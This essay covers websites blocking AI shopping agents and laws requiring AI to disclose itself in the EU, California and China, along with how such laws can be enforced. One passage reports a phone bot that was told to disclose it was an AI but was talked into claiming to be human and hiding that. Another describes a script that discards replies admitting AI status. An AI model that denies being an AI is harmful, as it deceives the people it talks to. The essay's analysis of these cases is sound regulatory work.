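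Amazon's motives are more mixed. It cites security and privacy, but it also earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never look at an ad. Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites. A more accurate detector wouldn't settle this dispute, because Amazon already knows Muse is an agent and doesn't want it on its site.

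Websites sometimes block customers' AI agents by accident. Meta's Muse ran into human-verification checks at Walmart even though the two companies are partners, and Walmart said it hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse. Some users say eBay banned them for using AI assistants. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the platforms' systems mistake a customer's agent for an attacker, or how many customers get their accounts back.

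*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises Meta's response to the blocks: a site that blocks a personal agent also blocks the customer using it. In August, a US appeals court accepted a similar argument when it lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. The court found that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law.

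That reasoning depended on how the agent worked. 杨 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, explains that Perplexity's assistant runs in the user's own browser. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, so those servers never contact Amazon's. Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud, which do contact the websites it visits, so a court could treat it differently. The ruling doesn't force Amazon to admit any agent. The court left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, but the main case continues.

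Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and others are drafting an open standard for how agents deal with businesses. 智东西 reported on 21 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. A shared standard could prevent accidents like the one at Walmart, but a platform that doesn't want agents could also use it to recognise and refuse them.

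## Can the law require AI to identify itself?

The law can require AI to identify itself, and the European Union, China and California already do so for many products. An authority can enforce this duty against a company it knows by using the company's product and checking for the disclosure. It has no comparable way to find an AI that someone runs in secret, because it would first have to tell that AI apart from people.

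### From a red flag to a statute

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposes a law modelled on Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The second requirement would apply even between machines, since someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car wants any bot acting as the dealer to identify itself.

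Walsh tested the idea on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When he asked whether it was a computer, it answered, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." When he asked whether it was human, it answered that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered. Siri fooled few adults in 2015, but Walsh worried that it could fool small children and people with dementia.

In The Atlantic in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on creating "counterfeit people", meaning AI that can pass for a person online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the proposal. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people would undermine that consent by distracting voters and exploiting their fears. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, called the proposal sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for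 such a law, though California had already had a narrow one for four years.

The laws passed since then mostly adopt Walsh's duty to announce but not his duty about design. Under these laws, a chatbot may have a human name, a warm voice and a habit of hesitating, as long as people learn that it is an AI.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties matter here:

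- Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction starts.
- Companies that provide systems which generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it, for example with a watermark.
- Organisations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

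The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties as requiring more than a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that users can't see, or a vague reference to an "assistant". Under the guidelines, the system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Siri's answers from 2015 would meet neither requirement.

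A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A code assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public doesn't. As AI gets better at sounding human, fewer products will qualify.

The Commission's guidelines interpret Article 50 as requiring an AI agent that books, buys or negotiates to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If the provider can't predict when the agent will meet a person, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever such a meeting is reasonably likely. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether an agent must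 also disclose whom it acts for.

The EU rule is narrower than Walsh's proposal because it does not cover contact between machines if no person is meant to see the result. An agent that deals only with a shop's software might not have to identify itself. The rule also exempts undercover AI that the law authorises for criminal investigations, but it does not exempt a police chatbot that takes reports of crime from the public.

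The duty to label doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they spread a deepfake on social media. The duty to announce an AI also doesn't cover text that a person reviews and sends. No disclosure duty in Article 50 therefore applies to the owner of the Reddit account that posts fluent replies at four in the morning if the owner reads a chatbot's replies and pastes them in as a hobby. If a program posts the same replies by itself, it is an AI bot on a social network, which the Commission lists as covered.

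The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, a week before Article 50 began to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. It delayed the duty to mark AI output only for systems already on the market before 2 August, giving their providers until 2 December 2026 to comply.

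The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), also changed who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for a system when the same corporate group provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines.

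### California and other US rules

California's SB 1001 has been in force since 1 July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if the user of the bot:

1. intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity,
2. does so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message, and
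3. wants to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

Under California's bot law, anyone who clearly discloses a bot is safe from liability. A bot that befriends lonely people or argues about films under a human name doesn't break the law unless it is also meant to sell something or sway an election. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that the law exempts online platforms. The law also doesn't give the deceived person a right to sue, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that plaintiffs might try the state's unfair-competition law.

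The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human, its operator must clearly notify users that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always give this notice and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours. The law exempts customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple smart speakers.

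The reasonable-person standard is close to a legal Turing test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify how to apply it. Experiments like Jones and Bergen's could help a court decide, though their judges were choosing between two strangers and were not customers of a companion app. An operator can avoid this question by always showing the notice.

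Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets users sue. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. If 5,000 users each proved an injury from one missing notice, the operator would owe at least $5 million.

A broader bill, AB 410, would have covered every autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Anyone using such a bot would have had to make sure it identified itself as a bot, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead anyone about what it was. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025 and a Senate committee held it back in August.

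Colorado, Utah and Maine have disclosure duties similar to SB 243's, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) lists several other American rules for particular situations. A 2024 California law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients, unless a licensed health worker has read them. The Federal Communications Commission banned scam robocalls with AI-generated voices, rather than requiring disclosure. An older California rule on automatic dialling is the most similar to the red flag. It requires a live human voice to introduce a recorded message, and mention any artificial voice, before the message plays.

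### China's three labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate content for users must add labels that people can notice and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must record who received that version and keep the record for at least six months.

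Unlike the EU and California, China also requires platforms to check uploaded content and label it according to the evidence that it is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't but the uploader declares that it is, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has neither but finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

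When the evidence is weak, a "suspected" label is better than a plain "AI" label because it shows the uncertainty. But an unmarked paragraph has no metadata, and a covert operator won't declare it. The platform then has only the text to judge, so it needs a detector, and detectors make errors.

### Testing a product or searching for a hidden one

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's chatbot admits to being an AI. An inspector opens an account, starts 300 conversations and asks in each one, in different words, whether a human is there. If the chatbot wrongly claims to be human in 1% of such conversations, the chance of catching it at least once is

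$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

The inspector needs about 3,000 conversations to have the same confidence of catching a chatbot that gives a false answer in one conversation out of a thousand. A regulator that can automate the questions can still do this cheaply.

The inspector already knows that an AI is answering, because the company sells the product as one. The test would therefore work even if the chatbot's conversation were otherwise statistically indistinguishable from a person's. It also carries no risk of falsely accusing a person, since only AI products are tested.

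Suppose the inspector asks an unknown forum account the same question. An honest AI will say it is an AI, but an AI whose operator has told it to lie will claim to be human, just as a person would. The question therefore has an advantage of 0 in telling people from AIs that break the law. The inspector has to find some other difference in their behaviour, so all the limits on detection still apply.

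Each law depends on these two tasks to a different degree:

| Rule | What an enforcer has to establish | Does it require finding hidden AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to announce an AI | Whether a known product informs people | No, for known products |
| EU duty to mark output | Whether a known product's output carries a working mark | No, for known products |
| EU duty to label public-interest text | Whether AI wrote the text and whether anyone reviewed it | Often |
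| SB 1001 | Who runs the account, whether it is a bot, and what its user intended | Usually |
| SB 243 | Whether a known companion app shows its notices | No |
| China's duty on generators | Whether a known product adds its labels | No |
| China's duty on platforms | Whether the platform checks and labels uploads | The platform has to look for it |

SB 1001 is the hardest of these to enforce. An account that posts under a woman's name and praises a brand of vitamins may belong to a customer, a paid reviewer or a bot. A prosecutor who proves that it is a bot must still prove intent, and a transcript alone is not enough to do that.

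The EU's rule on public-interest text has a similar problem. In its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission says the exemption from disclosure requires a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, or an editor to exercise real control over it, and that correcting the spelling isn't enough. A carefully reviewed article and one that nobody read could contain the same words, so even with a perfect detector, an inspector couldn't tell from the text whether the publisher broke the rule.

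### What an AI does when someone asks

A banner saying that a chatbot is AI is easy to test because ordinary software displays it in every conversation. The chatbot's answer to "Are you human?" is harder to test because it comes from the model and can vary with the wording of the question, the model's instructions and the earlier conversation. If a chatbot is asked this question a million times a year and answers falsely once in a thousand times, it gives a thousand false answers a year.

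According to the Assembly committee's analysis, WIRED journalists tested a phone bot from Bland AI in 2024, in a staged call to a patient on behalf of a dermatologist's office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the journalists easily got it to claim to be human. After they suggested that the patient might be uncomfortable talking to an AI, it said it would keep its identity secret. It changed its answer only when they told it to consider its ethical standards. One call with one product can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an instruction to disclose isn't a safeguard if a later instruction can override it.

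In Turing tests, models such as GPT-4.5 pose as people because researchers tell them to. Whether a model poses as a human therefore depends heavily on its operator's instructions, and a regulator that tests only a chatbot's default version will miss this. The regulator should also test the chatbot as business customers set it up, with a name, a job and a backstory, and ask whether it is an AI.

A provider could train its model to disclose that it is an AI whatever persona a customer assigns. That would protect people from careless customers, but a determined one could get around it with a short script that checks each reply before sending it, discards any that mention being an AI, and requests another.

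The committee considered the duty feasible for those who want to comply. The disclosure can appear in a first message or a banner, and developers can test for false answers before release with software that generates large numbers of hostile prompts.

### Evidence from records

An investigator with legal powers can use company records instead of relying on behaviour. Suppose a dating site has 200 profiles that together send two million words a day. Former users suspect that AI writes the messages, but the site says that three employees do. At 40 words a minute for eight hours, three people would type 57,600 words, about 3% of the total. Payroll records and message counts would be enough to disprove the site's claim, without any analysis of style.

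Other records can show what did write the messages:

- Invoices show that the site paid an AI company, and roughly how much text it bought.
- The AI company's logs may contain the messages themselves. A match on a 40-word message is very hard to explain away.
- The site's own software contains the instructions it gave the model, which may include an order to deny being an AI.
- An employee who set up the system can describe what it was for, which is the best evidence of intent under a law like SB 1001.

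Evidence from records such as invoices does not get harder to obtain as AI improves, because paying for a model leaves an invoice even if the model writes exactly like a person. The University of Zurich itself also confirmed that its project had used AI accounts in online forums, which is firmer evidence than any detector's result for the comments.

Records are useful only if an investigator knows whose to request. That is simple with a registered company, but with an anonymous account the investigator has to start from the platform's data, such as network addresses and payment details, which may lead to a rented server abroad. If someone runs an openly released model on their own computer, no AI supplier has logs to search.

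A detector or a complaint can still help an investigator choose which accounts to look at first. The investigator can then, for example, ask the platform to preserve those accounts' records. Under the AI Act, anyone who believes a company has broken Article 50 can complain to the authority, and users who sue under SB 243 can demand a company's documents in court.

A news search for enforcement cases under Article 50 found only explainers. By early December 2026, the duty to announce an AI had applied for four months, and the duty to mark output had applied to older systems for only a few days, so the lack of reported cases doesn't yet show much about how either duty will work.

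### Those who ignore the duty

One objection to disclosure laws is that the people who cause the most harm won't comply. The California Assembly committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots. Openly released models make evasion easier. The AI Act covers complete AI systems even when they are free and open source, but the guidelines exempt someone who publishes only a model or another component. Whoever turns that model into a chatbot and offers it under their own name becomes the chatbot's provider and takes on the duty. A covert operator has the same duty if the definition of a provider fits, but can't be fined without being identified.

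This is a good argument against expecting disclosure laws to stop fraud or foreign propaganda, but a weaker one against having them. Much of the confusion about who is human comes from known companies with something to lose, such as those that run helpdesks, companion apps and sales lines. They may not want to defraud anyone, yet still find that customers stay on the line longer when a bot is presented as a person. A fine of 3% of turnover can give them a reason to disclose the bot anyway.

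A disclosure law also makes some cases easier to prove. Without one, a prosecutor who learns of a covert bot from a leaked contract has to prove fraud or some other wrong. Under a general duty to disclose, the missing notice is itself the offence. SB 1001 loses most of this benefit because it also requires proof of deceptive intent.

### Making people prove they are human

A harder objection is that enforcing a disclosure duty may force people who have done nothing wrong to reveal their identities, as Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech*. Suppose the police accuse an anonymous critic of a mayor of running an undeclared bot. The critic can't disprove the accusation by writing more posts, since an AI could write those too. The surest defence is for the critic to reveal who they are, which may be what the mayor wanted.

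The danger grows as AI improves. When bots were clumsy, most people accused of being one could clear themselves with a few lively replies. If behaviour no longer separates people from AI, the accused have to rely on evidence from outside the transcript, and most such evidence is tied to a name. A personhood credential would keep a critic's name private, but it can't show whether the critic or an AI wrote the posts, so an accuser could repeat the charge.

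This objection has little force against SB 243 and the EU's duties on known providers, because they can be enforced by testing a chatbot, which unmasks nobody. It has more force against SB 1001 and any general search for undeclared accounts. A legislature could reduce the risk by putting the burden of proof on the accuser and allowing only courts to make a platform identify an account.

The Commission's reading of the rule for agents creates a version of the problem even when everyone is honest. If an agent must disclose who it acts for, someone who posts under a pseudonym could lose their anonymity by letting an agent answer a message. It is unclear whether giving a pseudonym would satisfy the rule.

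### Is a bot's disclosure compelled speech?

In the United States, a disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Rules for chatbots can affect human speech because people write their code, and some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to AB 410 on First Amendment grounds, arguing that requiring disclosure from all bots, rather than only from malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and is unconstitutional.

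The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both points debatable. It argued that nobody chooses the sentences a generative model produces, so they are less clearly anyone's protected expression. It cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between an algorithm's output and a person's right to speak. The committee also noted that AB 410 would still let a bot discuss any subject, and that courts usually judge disclosure rules less strictly than limits on what people may say.

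The committee's reply is convincing for a company's general-purpose chatbot, whose makers don't know what it will say next, but less so for a satirical bot that someone has spent weeks shaping to express exactly their own views. The committee accepted that the bill might affect free speech in such cases. Its amendments would have excluded some of these cases by limiting the bill to bots that act on their own and could pass for human. AB 410 never became law, so no court has ruled on it.

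### Do labels make unlabelled accounts more convincing?

If honest operators label their AI, people may start to assume that anything without a label is human, especially when they read in a hurry. That assumption would make it easier for covert bots to pass as human. A missing label is only weak evidence of a person, for the same reason that a missing watermark is.

Suppose a disclosure law removes a share $r$ of covert bots, and the remaining ones succeed $t$ times as often because people have become less suspicious. The harm from covert bots changes by a factor of

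$$(1-r)\,t.$$

If the law removes 20% of them and the rest succeed 1.5 times as often, the harm rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If it removes half of them, the harm falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). These numbers are illustrative, but $r$, the share removed, is likely to be small for fraud, since fraudsters have the least reason to comply.

Disclosures could also make people less trusting. The Assembly committee expected that frequent disclosures would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful, especially older people. In that case $t$ would be below 1, and even a law that every fraudster ignored would reduce the harm. The wording of the notice may matter, because "You are talking to an AI" informs people about only one conversation. A platform could add that accounts without a label may also be AI, which would at least avoid implying that they are human.
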